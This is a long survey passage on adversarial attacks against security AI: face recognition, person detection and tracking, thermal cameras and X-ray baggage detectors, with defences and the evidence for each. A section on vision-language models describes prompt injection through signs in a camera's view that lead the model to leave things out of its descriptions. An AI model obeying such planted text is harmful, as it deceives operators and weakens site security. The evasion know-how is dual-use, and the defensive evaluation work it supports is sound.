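*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that is the largest recent comparison of defences. The organisers made every attack without access to the competitors' models, using a public ArcFace model as the surrogate. Competitors trained on examples of ten attack methods. The secret test used four methods, three of them new to the competitors, and included 44,000 evasion and 220,000 impersonation attempts. All the attacks were digital alterations of photographs, so the results apply more directly to uploads and injected images than to anything worn at a gate.

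In one track, competitors built detectors for altered images. The winning detector missed 0.19% of attacks and flagged 3.5% of clean photographs. Another team's detector flagged only 0.43% of clean photographs but missed 8.7% of attacks. Its misses came largely from one unfamiliar attack, a grid of black lines over the face. At a gate with 10,000 honest travellers a day, the winning detector would raise about 350 false alarms and the other about 43.

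In the other track, competitors built recognition systems designed to keep working under attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the two best teams' systems. One system blurred each image before recognition, and the other used a neural network to restore each image.

| Change to the photograph | Aim | Success against blurring | Success against restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of black lines | Evasion | 71% | 73% |
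| Coarse corruption of pixel values | Evasion | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| Optimised noise in local patches | Evasion | 41% | 28% |
| Optimised noise in local patches | Impersonation | 20% | 14% |
| Optimised noise, made to work at several scales | Evasion | 14% | 21% |
| Optimised noise, made to work at several scales | Impersonation | 6% | 11% |

The two most successful methods just damaged the image, without using gradients. A site can handle this by rejecting poor-quality images and sending the person to a guard. Among the optimised attacks, evasion succeeded roughly twice as often as impersonation against both systems, which is consistent with the geometry.

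The success rates may not carry over to commercial products, because the competing recognition systems were weak. Even the winner had an equal error rate of 4.1% on clean photographs, far worse than ordinary commercial products achieve in NIST's tests. Most importantly, the organisers did not adapt their attacks to the competitors' defences.

### Training, cleaning and combining

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training process. At each step, the software searches for the most harmful change within the permitted limit ε, then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway:

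choose the network that minimises the average of (the largest loss over all |δᵢ| ≤ ε)

In the linear example, such training would favour a model that relies on fewer pixels. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 weights remained at 0.01 and the rest were zero, the largest shift would fall from 1 to 0.2. The model would also lose any useful information in the other 8,000 pixels, which helps explain why robust networks are often less accurate on ordinary images. The inner search also slows training, because the software has to attack its own network repeatedly.

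Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *FACESEC* found that attacks using patterned face masks usually remained potent against adversarially trained models. The one adversarially trained system in the 2025 challenge came last, but its equal error rate on clean photographs was 39%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its result shows how badly such training can go wrong, but is little evidence of what a well-trained version could do.

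Input purification blurs, compresses or restores the image before recognition to try to remove the pattern. If four neighbouring pixels are changed by +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01, averaging them cancels the changes, but it does not affect a coarser pattern that brightens all four by 0.01. Physical patterns have to be fairly coarse to survive printing, distance and camera blur, so purification probably protects better against altered image files than against glasses or face paint.

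A model ensemble uses several different networks to compare faces. If a pattern fools each of two networks 20% of the time and the failures are independent, it fools both only 4% of the time. Transferability makes failures overlap, so the real benefit is smaller. Networks with different architectures and training data should help more than two versions of one product. The face-paint pattern transferred unevenly between networks, which suggests that combining different networks can work.

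How to combine the two networks' answers depends on the task. A door should open only if both networks find a match, which makes impersonation harder but rejects more genuine users. A watchlist system should raise an alarm if either network finds a match, which makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms. Attackers can also optimise a pattern against an ensemble, as Leonenkova and colleagues did with their three surrogates.

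A staffed checkpoint has a cheaper defence against worn attacks, which is to ask people to remove hats, glasses and anything else covering the face. This takes away much of the area these patterns use. An unattended door can instead refuse faces that are partly covered. Neither measure stops attacks that use make-up or light, and both need an alternative for people who must keep something on for medical or religious reasons.

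### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

A defence that stops known attacks may fail once an attacker optimises against it. Tremoço and colleagues cite earlier studies that often found traditional defences, such as image preprocessing and adversarial training, insufficient against unseen and adaptive attacks. An adaptive evaluation therefore gives the tester full knowledge of the defence. If d is a purification step, the tester attacks f(d(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ). Against blurring, this produces coarser patterns that the blur doesn't remove. If PAD is also running, the tester has to fool both the matcher and PAD with the same pattern.

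Some defences look strong only because they make the gradient useless. Suppose a system rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels before recognition. A tiny change usually doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack program stops making progress. A tester can get around this by treating the rounding as a smooth function when calculating the gradient, then checking the result on the real system. If a defence changes the image at random, the tester averages over many random versions, which is another use of expectation over transformation.

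A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the testers may have lacked time or skill. A useful report therefore states what the testers knew about the system, how many attempts they made and whether they tried to adapt their attack. It also gives the share of genuine users rejected at the same settings, since a system can resist every pattern by rejecting everyone.

Owners will struggle to find test results on optimised patterns for commercial products. NIST's face recognition tests cover presentation attack detection (PAD) but do not explicitly address adversarial machine learning, according to Tremoço and colleagues, so a good PAD result is weak evidence that a product resists optimised patterns. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) argues that a defence should cover spoofing, adversarial changes and digital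 manipulation together, because a system's owner may not know which one an attacker will choose.

### Use outside research

All the successes above come from researchers' own tests. They show what an optimised pattern can do, but not whether intruders or wanted people use one.

Successful evasion is hard to count, because a watchlist camera that misses a wanted person records the same result as it would for a stranger. A site that keeps video could later search it for people wearing unusual patterns, or run a second recognition network over the same footage and check where the two disagree. The second network should preferably have a different architecture, as in an ensemble, because the same pattern is then less likely to fool both.

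The effort of making optimised patterns may discourage attackers from using them in practice. Printed photographs and replays already deceive matchers most of the time, so an attacker facing a door without good PAD has little reason to optimise a pattern. Attackers have more reason to do so as PAD improves, particularly at unattended doors.

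## Hiding from person detection and tracking in video

Attackers also optimise patterns to mislead the object detectors in video analytics, as they do for face recognition. These patterns are meant to lower the score that determines whether the software marks a person, so that an intruder can cross a fence line without raising an alarm. Anyone watching the same video can still see the intruder plainly, so the attack matters most at sites where software alone monitors most of the cameras.

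### Many boxes for one person

A detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects. YOLOv2, the target of the earliest attacks on person detection, divides the image into a coarse grid and proposes five boxes in each cell. An image 416 pixels square gives 13 by 13 cells and 845 boxes. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a probability for each category. The two combine as

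person score = objectness × probability of "person"

A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8 scores 0.72. If the alert threshold is 0.4, a patch that lowers the objectness to 0.45 cuts the score to 0.36, and the box disappears.

Usually several boxes cover the same person, and the detector removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Suppose three boxes on one person score 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60. Normally the first survives and the other two go. If a patch pushes only the first below the threshold, that box no longer deletes anything, and the second takes its place. The attacker therefore has to bring down every box on the person:

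minimise the average over T of max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The scores s₁ to sₙ are for the boxes on the wearer, and T represents the simulated conditions, as in expectation over transformation. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so an attacker needs to change only that answer. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also describes person detectors as harder to fool than classifiers.

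In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026), Yan, Hu and colleagues attacked three parts of the detector at once. Their patch lowers the scores, shifts the boxes away from the person and makes the remaining boxes more likely to delete each other. Leaving out any of the three weakened the attack. They argue that attacking the scores alone leaves accurate boxes in place, from which later steps can still recover a detection.

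### From a cardboard print to whole outfits

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, optimised a patch that a person could hold in front of the body. Pasted into test photographs, it cut the share of people that YOLOv2 detected from 100% to 26%. The baseline is 100% because the researchers counted the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs as correct. A patch of random noise cut the share only to 87%, so most of the effect came from the optimisation rather than from covering part of the body. The researchers showed example footage of the printed patch but gave no success rate for it. The patches worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

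A shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves, which distorts the pattern. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) optimised their pattern to account for these distortions. Their shirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%. A patch made by Thys and colleagues' method and printed on a shirt hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18%. The new shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees off-centre, but beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. In digital tests, a pattern optimised against one of the two detectors fooled the other only 10 to 13% of the time.

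Xu and colleagues also set the detection threshold at 0.7, so a wearer who scored 0.6 counted as hidden. At a site with a threshold of 0.5, that person would have raised an alarm. Differences in threshold alone make success rates from different studies hard to compare.

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) repeated the pattern over the whole garment so that some of it faces the camera whichever way the wearer turns. Most of the strongest recent attacks use clothing this way.

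Yan and colleagues still used a patch. On pedestrian photographs, it reduced average precision, a single score that reflects both missed people and false boxes, from 100% to between 1% and 28%, depending on the detector. YOLOv9, the newest detector they tested, fell to 7%. But their measured trials with printed patches covered distances of only 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Few security cameras are that close to people, so the trials are weak evidence of how the patch would perform at a fence line.

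Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, tested printed outfits in 200 video clips. The clothes hid their wearers from YOLOv3, the detector they were optimised against, in 86% of frames. They also hid them from four other detectors in 63 to 84% of frames at a threshold of 0.3, which makes evasion harder than the 0.7 used by Xu and colleagues. Attacks evidently transfer between detectors much better than they did in 2019, so keeping the make of detector secret now offers less protection.

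All these rates come from researchers' own trials, but privacy advocates have also adopted such patterns as anti-surveillance fashion, according to *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). A guard who notices such a pattern at a gate has reason to look more closely, but the wearer may only object to being filmed.

### Defences inside the detector

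Some defences search each frame for a patch and remove it. Others filter the image, limit unusually strong signals inside the network, or use adversarial training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, tested nine of these defences on Faster R-CNN with printed shirts and trousers. They optimised one outfit against the undefended detector and another against the undefended, adversarially trained and signal-limiting versions together. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the share of images in which the detector missed them, for each outfit.

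| Defence | Outfit that ignores defences | Outfit optimised against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| Filtering regions with unusually complex detail | 25% | 70% |
| Smoothing sharp detail | 28% | 83% |
| Limiting strong internal signals | 95% | 98% |
| Finding and removing patches | 96% | 96% |

The patch finder gave no protection against either outfit, probably because a patterned shirt doesn't look like the separate patches it was trained to find. It also cut average precision from 89% to 48% on simulated people in clothes with random, harmless patterns. A more recent patch detector kept nearly all the accuracy but gave no protection either.

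Adversarial training looks excellent in the first column and poor in the second. A vendor who tests only with published patterns would report results like those in the first column. The version tested used faint changes to whole images, so training on adversarial clothing might work better. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors specifically against attacks that people can carry or wear.

None of the nine defences is certified, meaning that none comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the result for a given image. One way to get such a proof is to make several copies of each frame and black out a different region in each, so that any patch of the stated size is fully covered in at least one copy. That copy is the same with or without the patch, so if the detector finds the person in every copy of the frame without the patch, it will also find them in the copy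 that covers it, whatever the patch's pattern.

The proof holds only if the system accepts a detection from any single copy, which raises false alarms. With 16 copies and a false alarm rate of 0.1% on each, the combined rate could reach 1.6%. The detector also has to run 16 times per frame. It must recognise people with a large part of the picture blacked out, which fails for anyone far away because the blacked-out region can cover them completely. Clothing causes the same problem at any distance, since a region large enough to hide the outfit hides most of the person. Certification therefore works better against a held-up print than against the garments Zhang and colleagues tested.

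### What a hidden frame is worth

A camera that records 25 frames a second gives the detector many chances to find someone. One missed frame matters little because the tracker bridges short gaps. If an attack hides someone in a share p of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that n frames in a row all miss is

P(n misses) = pⁿ

If p is 80%, the chance of staying hidden for ten frames is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and ten frames last less than half a second. The chance of staying hidden for two seconds of video is about 1 in 70,000.

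Neighbouring frames in real video are strongly correlated. They show nearly the same pose, angle and light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose the detector still misses the person in 80% of frames overall, but each miss is followed by another miss 97% of the time. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.8 × 0.97⁹, or about 61%.

In Zhou and colleagues' trials with real clothes, the outfits hid the wearer in 86% of frames and throughout 40% of clips. If frames were independent, the wearer would go undetected throughout a clip of only 50 frames about 0.06% of the time. A 40% rate would correspond to about six independent frames. The researchers also applied a slightly stricter condition to whole clips than to single frames, so the real correlation between frames may be even stronger.

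A buyer who sees only the average over frames may think two outfits almost equally dangerous when one is far more likely to hide its wearer for a whole clip. When Zhou and colleagues optimised the clothes for single frames instead of whole walking sequences, the share of frames in which the wearer was hidden fell from 86% to 71%, but the share of clips in which the wearer was hidden throughout fell from 40% to 4%.

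However, an intruder may not need to be hidden in every frame. If a tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm a new track, and an attack hides someone in 80% of independent frames, the tracker has a 47% chance of confirming a track within 100 frames. Correlation between frames is a disadvantage for the intruder here because visible frames also come in clusters. In the example with the 97% figure, a person who becomes visible stays visible for at least three frames about 77% of the time.

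In the April 2026 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro argue that success per frame is a poor measure of risk. It can overstate the danger, because a tracker may recover the person a moment later or a thermal camera may still detect them. It can also understate the danger, because an attack that rarely hides anyone may still attach a lasting wrong identity to a track. They recommend reporting how long an attack lasts, how well it works with other cameras and at other distances, whether it works across sensors, and whether someone could plausibly wear it. They find that few papers cover all of these.

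Their argument is convincing, and Zhou and colleagues' two sets of figures support it. Success per frame is useful for comparing detectors under equal conditions, but a site's security staff need to know the share of complete walks that end without an alarm. That share depends on the site's own alert rule, so testers have to measure it with the detector, tracker and rule running together.

The tracker can also provide a defence. People normally leave the picture at its edge or through a door, so software can flag a track that ends in the middle of an open yard. It can also search again around the predicted position with a lower detection threshold. Both checks produce false alarms where people pass behind vehicles or pillars, and neither helps if the tracker never started a track. Simple motion detection can still work in that case, because it reacts to changing pixels whether or not the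 detector recognises a person. But animals, shadows and moving branches also set it off, so it suits an empty strip between two fences better than a busy entrance.

### Switched identities and false tracks

When a system uses a tracker, an attacker can target more than the person score. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) compared two attacks on a self-driving car's tracker, which kept lost tracks for 60 frames. A patch that hid an object would have had to work in more than 98% of frames to make the tracker drop it. Shifting the detected box sent the track along a false path after only two or three frames on average. The test was digital. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), Wang, Man and colleagues doubt that one printed patch could both erase the true box and create a false one.

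Wang and colleagues describe another digital attack that erases a person's box and surrounds the person with false ones. The tracker starts tracks for the false boxes and may assign one of their identities to the real box when it returns. The attack did not work against advanced trackers that also compare appearance. An attacker would need access to the video feed, so protecting the cameras and network is the first defence. *PapMOT* (2025) extended attacks on tracking to the physical world with a printed patch that disrupts both detection and the matching of boxes to tracks.

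Wang and colleagues' own attack needs no pattern at all. It relies on how someone walks near another person, since the tracker simply picks the pairing of boxes and predicted positions with the best total overlap. Suppose the boxes and predictions of two people, A and B, overlap as follows:

| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Box of A | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Box of B | 0.5 | 0.4 |

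The correct pairing has a total overlap of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the swapped pairing has 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The tracker therefore swaps the two identities, and a guard who has marked A as a suspect may now be following B.

In simulated surveillance scenes, computer-controlled walkers caused the tracker the attack was designed for to swap their identities in every trial, and five other trackers to do so in 74 to 93% of trials. Human walkers, who can't follow an optimised path so precisely, succeeded much less often. When a rooftop camera filmed two people in similar clothes, the success rate ranged from 0 to 45%, depending on the tracker. Trackers mixed up identities in up to 14% of ordinary crossings, so part of the effect is normal tracker error.

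Image filters and patch detectors are useless against this attack because every frame is genuine, but the choice of tracker matters a great deal. StrongSORT, which compares appearance and adapts its motion model to the quality of each detection, made no identity errors in the rooftop trials. Another tracker that compares appearance made identity errors in 45% of trials when the two people dressed alike and 22.5% when they dressed differently. Where staff wear identical overalls or high-visibility jackets, comparing appearance will help less than a product demonstration suggests.

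A site can also treat identity as uncertain whenever two tracks come very close to each other. The software can mark both tracks and keep them linked until a badge reader or face camera confirms who is who. This would add work in a crowded lobby, but not much in a restricted corridor where close encounters are rare.

### Cameras that see heat

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that people and objects emit. A printed colour pattern may barely show in a thermal image, so a person it hides from an ordinary camera can remain plainly visible. Attackers have to change the heat pattern instead. Dela Cruz and colleagues list a range of such attacks demonstrated since 2021, some using clothing. *AdvDyn* (October 2026) describes a patch based on emissivity, a measure of how readily a surface gives off heat.

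Other attacks target visible-light and thermal cameras together. Long and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, built a shirt that looks plain black until its wearer switches it on. Within 50 seconds, it shows one pattern to ordinary cameras and another to thermal ones. The researchers present it as a privacy measure and report success rates above 80% in physical tests in places such as rooms, streets and a shopping centre.

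That figure is surprisingly high, because the visible pattern succeeded in only 38 to 54% of cases in digital tests on one standard set of photographs, and printing usually weakens a pattern. The infrared pattern did better, at 80 to 89% on another set. The physical scenes may have been easier than the photographs, and the team made shirts from only its ten best patterns. The reported limits, about 30 metres for the visible pattern and 35 degrees off-centre, are based on example scenes, with no success rates given for each distance and angle.

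Even so, a guard who inspects clothing at the entrance would see only a plain shirt, and a test that films someone before activation would show both cameras working. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore want tests to cover garments both before and after activation. A site can also repeat its checks further inside, where a guard or a second camera might see the activated pattern.

How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule that combines the two, as with two face recognition networks. Suppose either camera can raise the alarm, and an ordinary printed outfit hides its wearer from the visible camera in 80% of walks and from the thermal camera in 5%. If the cameras fail independently, both miss the wearer in only 4% of walks. An outfit that hides its wearer from each camera in 80% of walks would escape both in 64% if the failures are independent, and in 80% if the cameras always fail together.

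A system that accepts an alarm from either camera gets the false alarms of both, while one that requires both to agree can be defeated by fooling only one. A better compromise is to raise an immediate alarm when both cameras detect a person and send disagreements to an operator. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal images as a sign of attack.

Ordinary and thermal cameras can also produce conflicting detections when there is no attack. An ordinary camera picks up little on a dark night, and a thermal camera loses contrast when the ground is about as warm as a body. The software should therefore give a conflict less weight when conditions favour one sensor. It also needs the two views aligned, or it will mistake a person who appears at the edge of only one picture for an attack on the other camera.

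### Text in the picture

Some newer systems pass footage to a vision-language model, which describes it in sentences or answers an operator's questions about it, such as whether anyone climbed the fence overnight. The model turns selected frames into embeddings, processes them with the question, and generates an answer word by word. SecurityInfoWatch's *When Surveillance Becomes Intelligence and Risk Becomes Invisible*, a trade-press opinion article, describes a broader move from cameras that record to systems that interpret scenes and sometimes start a response.

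These models can read, so an attacker can use visible text as a false label, a simpler tool than an optimised pattern. If a jacket has a maintenance company's name on the back, the model may describe its wearer as a maintenance worker, though anyone could have bought the jacket. A guard can make the same mistake but can also check the work schedule.

Text in the picture can also act as an instruction. The same model processes the operator's question and the words in the picture, and its training only imperfectly separates the instructions it should follow from those it should not. A sign containing instructions could lead the model to leave something out of its description. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as data changes its behavior. The attacker can do this by placing the sign in view of the camera, without access to the network.

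Success rates for patches and garments don't show how well scene-text attacks work. Optimised patterns exploit the computations of a particular detector, whereas text exploits the model's ability to read, which developers want it to have. A model that reads distant or blurred signs better may be easier to mislead. Dela Cruz and colleagues' survey classifies attacks on detection, tracking and thermal sensing but has no category for scene text, so a site that follows its checklist would still need to test for it separately.

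Such a test can include a control, as Thys and colleagues did with their noise patch. The tester films each scene without text, with irrelevant text and with misleading text, then asks the model the same questions each time. The irrelevant text provides a baseline for how often answers change regardless of what the text says. The attack counts as successful only if the misleading text changes answers more often than that.

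The number of frames the model receives also matters. If it receives one frame every five seconds, a person who crosses the view in four seconds may not appear in its input, and a single misleading frame can decide the answer. Yan and colleagues point out that video summaries and searches also inherit the detector's mistakes. If a detector selects the clips for the model to describe, an intruder who evades the detector will also be missing from the written record.

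The most reliable precaution is to limit what the model's answer can do. The answer can help an operator search recordings or sort alarms, but it shouldn't be able to cancel an alarm from the person detector or a fence sensor. If an instruction written in the scene then misleads the model, the description will be wrong, but the attacker won't gain a way in. The developer can also instruct the model to ignore text in the picture, which may help, but this relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

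Software can also find the text in a frame, blur it and ask the model the same question again. If the two answers differ, an operator looks at the footage. Permanently blurring the text in every frame would be a mistake, because investigators often need number plates and company names. The comparison roughly doubles the computation, so a site may want to reserve it for answers that affect an alarm.

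## Deceiving automated baggage and weapon scanners

A baggage scanner's X-ray image records how strongly the contents of a bag absorb the rays, so an attacker has to change what is in the bag. The printed patterns that hide a person from an ordinary camera have almost no effect on the scanner.

### What an X-ray image records

A beam of intensity I₀ that crosses a thickness x of one material emerges with intensity

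I = I₀ × e^(−μx)

The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the material and the energy of the rays. If μ is 0.5 per centimetre, 2 centimetres of the material lets through about 37% of the beam. A layer of ink a hundredth of a millimetre thick with the same μ lets through 99.95%, so a printed pattern barely shows up in the image.

One measurement can't distinguish a thin piece of a strongly absorbing material from a thick piece of a weakly absorbing one. A dual-energy scanner therefore measures at two energies. The logarithm of I₀/I equals μx, and dividing one result by the other cancels the thickness:

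ln(I₀/I) at low energy / ln(I₀/I) at high energy = μ(low) / μ(high)

If μ is 0.5 at the low energy and 0.25 at the high one, the ratio is 2 for any thickness of that material. The software uses such measurements to infer an atomic number and sort each part of the image into one of three material classes, each shown in a different colour. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, shade indicates density, from white for empty space to black where no rays get through. A black region hides its contents but also gives the operator an obvious reason to open the bag.

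X-ray absorption adds up along each ray, so overlapping objects blend together in a single view. This makes crowded bags hard for people and software to inspect, even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

### The X-Adv experiment

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked in *X-Adv*, a USENIX Security paper, whether an attacker could mislead an X-ray detector without using colour or texture. They wrote a program that simulates how a physical object appears in an X-ray image. They then calculated gradients through this simulation and a surrogate detector to optimise objects that made the detector misread a prohibited item in the same bag.

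In digital tests on four detectors, the attack lowered mean average precision (average precision averaged across item types) by about 50 points on one public dataset and 30 on another. One detector's score fell from 74% to 23%. Similar but unoptimised objects lowered it only to 68%, so most of the drop came from the optimisation rather than from clutter.

The researchers then made real objects and collected 80 images with a commercial scanner. The table gives the mean average precision of two detectors.

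| Condition | Detector designed for X-ray images | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91% | 95% |
| Optimised objects, arranged as calculated | 33% | 25% |
| The same, after slight movement | 51% | 57% |
| Arrangement left to chance | 76% | 76% |

Bags get tipped and jostled on the way to a scanner, so the last two rows are probably closer to what an attacker could expect.

Checkpoint operators need to know how many bags with a prohibited item raise no alarm, and average precision is also a poor measure of that. The main attack tried to make the detector give the wrong label, but a knife labelled as scissors can still raise an alarm. When Liu and colleagues optimised the objects to make the detector miss items instead, average precision fell less, to 39% rather than 23%, but the detector missed 28% more items.

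Retraining the detector partly restored its precision under attack. Adding simple artificial patches to the training images raised it from 23% to 47%, with almost no loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training with X-Adv's own objects raised it to 53%, still about 20 points below the same detector's score on ordinary images. Adversarial training with conventional pixel changes gave only limited protection.

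Liu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to recognise altered images. It was right only 57 to 77% of the time, so they concluded that it failed to generalise. That seems too pessimistic, because its scores ranked an altered image above an ordinary one in roughly 97 to 99% of pairs. The problem may have been mainly a badly chosen threshold, which a site could reset using its own images, although an attacker who knew about the classifier could try to deceive it too.

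### From research detectors to certified scanners

The X-Adv abstract describes an attack on a commercial inspection system, but only the scanner was commercial. The researchers trained their own detectors on images from that scanner because the manufacturer keeps its detection software secret. The experiment is good evidence that common detector designs are vulnerable, but much weaker evidence about certified airport products, which have different training data, thresholds and software.

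Later research has focused more on ordinary accuracy than on new attacks. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), which proposes a robust detector for dual-energy images, still cites X-Adv three years later. Progress is slow partly because public X-ray datasets are small. *BGM* (2024) attributes their size to privacy rules and limited access to machines. One of the two datasets used in X-Adv's digital tests covers only five types of cutting tool and consists of artificially composed images.

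Even without an attacker, a detector trained on images from one scanner loses accuracy on images from another. *ALDI-ray* (2025) attributes this to differences in the imaging device, the scanning geometry and the way software reconstructs the image. More varied training data can reduce the loss. In *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection* (2021), a detector trained only on coloured images reached an average precision of 76% on laptops scanned by a different machine. When the training also included the separate high-energy, low-energy and atomic-number images, the best result was 84%. *ALDI-ray* adapts the detector to the new scanner and reports that this improves results.

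These differences probably hinder attackers too, since an object optimised for one machine's images may not work on another's. Attackers also can't practise easily, because each trial at an airport checkpoint risks a search and arrest, whereas anyone can open an account with a commercial face recognition service. Someone with inside access to the scanner or its software would have a considerable advantage.

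Defenders should repeat accuracy tests after changing the scanner, even if the detection software stays the same. Independent researchers cannot test certified models because details about them are secret, so buyers have little public evidence of how well these products resist optimised objects. There is also little public evidence that anyone has used such objects outside research.

### What the operator sees

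A checkpoint can divide the work between software and operator in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the operator views | If the software misses an item |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Every image, with suspicious areas marked | The operator may still find it |
| Automatic referral | Every image, but flagged bags always go to a further search | The operator may still find it |
| Alarm-only screening | Only flagged images | Nobody looks at the image |

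Suppose the software misses 10% of prohibited items, and an operator who views every image finds 80% of those. Then 2% of prohibited items get through. With alarm-only screening, where the operator views only flagged images, all 10% get through. If an attack raises the software's miss rate to 60%, 12% get through when the operator views every image, and 60% get through with alarm-only screening. These figures assume that the operator handles every flagged item correctly and stays equally attentive.

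People and software make different mistakes. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares their decisions on 33,819 images. An expert judged that 8,627 of these should have led to a rejection. The model wrongly cleared 339 that the inspectors caught, and the inspectors wrongly cleared 840 that the model caught. The model had a lower miss rate, but it flagged about 20% of harmless images, compared with 5% for the inspectors. The expert worked from images, so an item that everyone overlooked would count as harmless.

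Highlighting suspicious areas of a bag can cause screeners to miss other threats. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed how 99 professional airport screeners performed in a simulation. The software marked possible explosives, and the screeners also had to look for guns and knives. When it marked a harmless area in a bag that had a knife elsewhere, the share of knives that screeners missed was about 8 percentage points higher than in a group whose false alarms occurred only on harmless bags. This may be because screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm.

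The software marked 75% of the explosives, but the screeners found 90 to 93%, so they caught at least 60% of the unmarked ones. Huegli and colleagues take the results as evidence against complacency. However, only 48 of the software's 80 alarms were correct, so the screeners had little reason to rely on it. A more accurate product might well make them less careful. CASRA (2025), a Swiss research centre, ran an eye-tracking experiment to test whether screeners look less carefully when software marks guns and knives for them, but was still analysing the data when it announced the study.

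Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to a further search, while screeners continue to inspect the images for other items. This automatic referral stops operators from wrongly dismissing an alarm, but it requires a low false alarm rate. The two-dimensional systems they describe falsely flag 6 to 20% of harmless bags, all of which would be searched unnecessarily.

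Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested a mode that hid every image the software judged safe. The 18 participants, all students, trusted this mode most when the software was 90% reliable. At that level, the software would label one in ten prohibited items as safe, and participants would never see them. With only six students at each reliability level, most differences in trust were not statistically significant, but the result fits the worry that good average performance makes people comfortable with misses they cannot see.

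When Zhou's participants saw every image, they improved less on the software's performance as the software became more reliable. With simple "danger" or "safe" advice, their ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones exceeded the software's by about 70% at the lowest reliability level and 11% at the highest. But Zhou tested ordinary errors, and an operator's second opinion regains much of its value when an attack makes good software fail.

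### Automatic clearance in 2026

Airports already use this software routinely, at least to assist staff. In January 2026, Fraport announced in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that such software was in regular operation on more than 50 computed tomography (CT) scanners at Frankfurt Airport. It marks prohibited items in carry-on bags, and security staff make the final decisions.

Regulators have also begun to approve alarm-only screening. In April, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) certified Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector for use with a particular CT scanner (Bielby, 2026). The company says this "clears the way" for alarm-only screening (Smiths Detection, 2026). Italy's aviation authority certified the product in July (Pack, 2026). A competitor, SeeTrue AI (2026), announced in January that ECAC had certified its software for use on two other manufacturers'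 scanners, following Dutch approval in 2025.

Certification permits a practice but does not show that any airport has adopted it. The clearest public account of routine use, from Frankfurt, describes software assisting human screeners. An airport considering the change should ask whether the certification tests included objects designed to mislead the software as well as ordinary prohibited items.

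*AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes software of this kind for screening airport workers. It lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, among the risks and recommends human oversight. In alarm-only screening, that oversight has to include checking some of the cleared bags, or nobody will notice what the software misses.

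### Evolv and the problem of ordinary misses

Walk-through weapon detectors at schools and stadiums can miss weapons even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv, whose Express scanners were in more than 800 schools. The agency alleged that the company had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and outperform metal detectors.

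FTC commissioner Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects. According to the complaint, quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Express detects only metallic objects, and calling it a weapon detector instead of a metal detector is "solely a marketing distinction".

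In October 2022, a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of all harmless entrants set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to check 500 of them every morning. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take more than four hours of staff time.

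Evolv also promoted a test report as independent, but the complaint alleges that the company helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative information. A buyer should ask who designed a test, who paid for it and whether the supplier could edit the results.

The FTC's case against Evolv ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy and requires it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The case concerned advertising, and the missed knife is not evidence of an adversarial attack.

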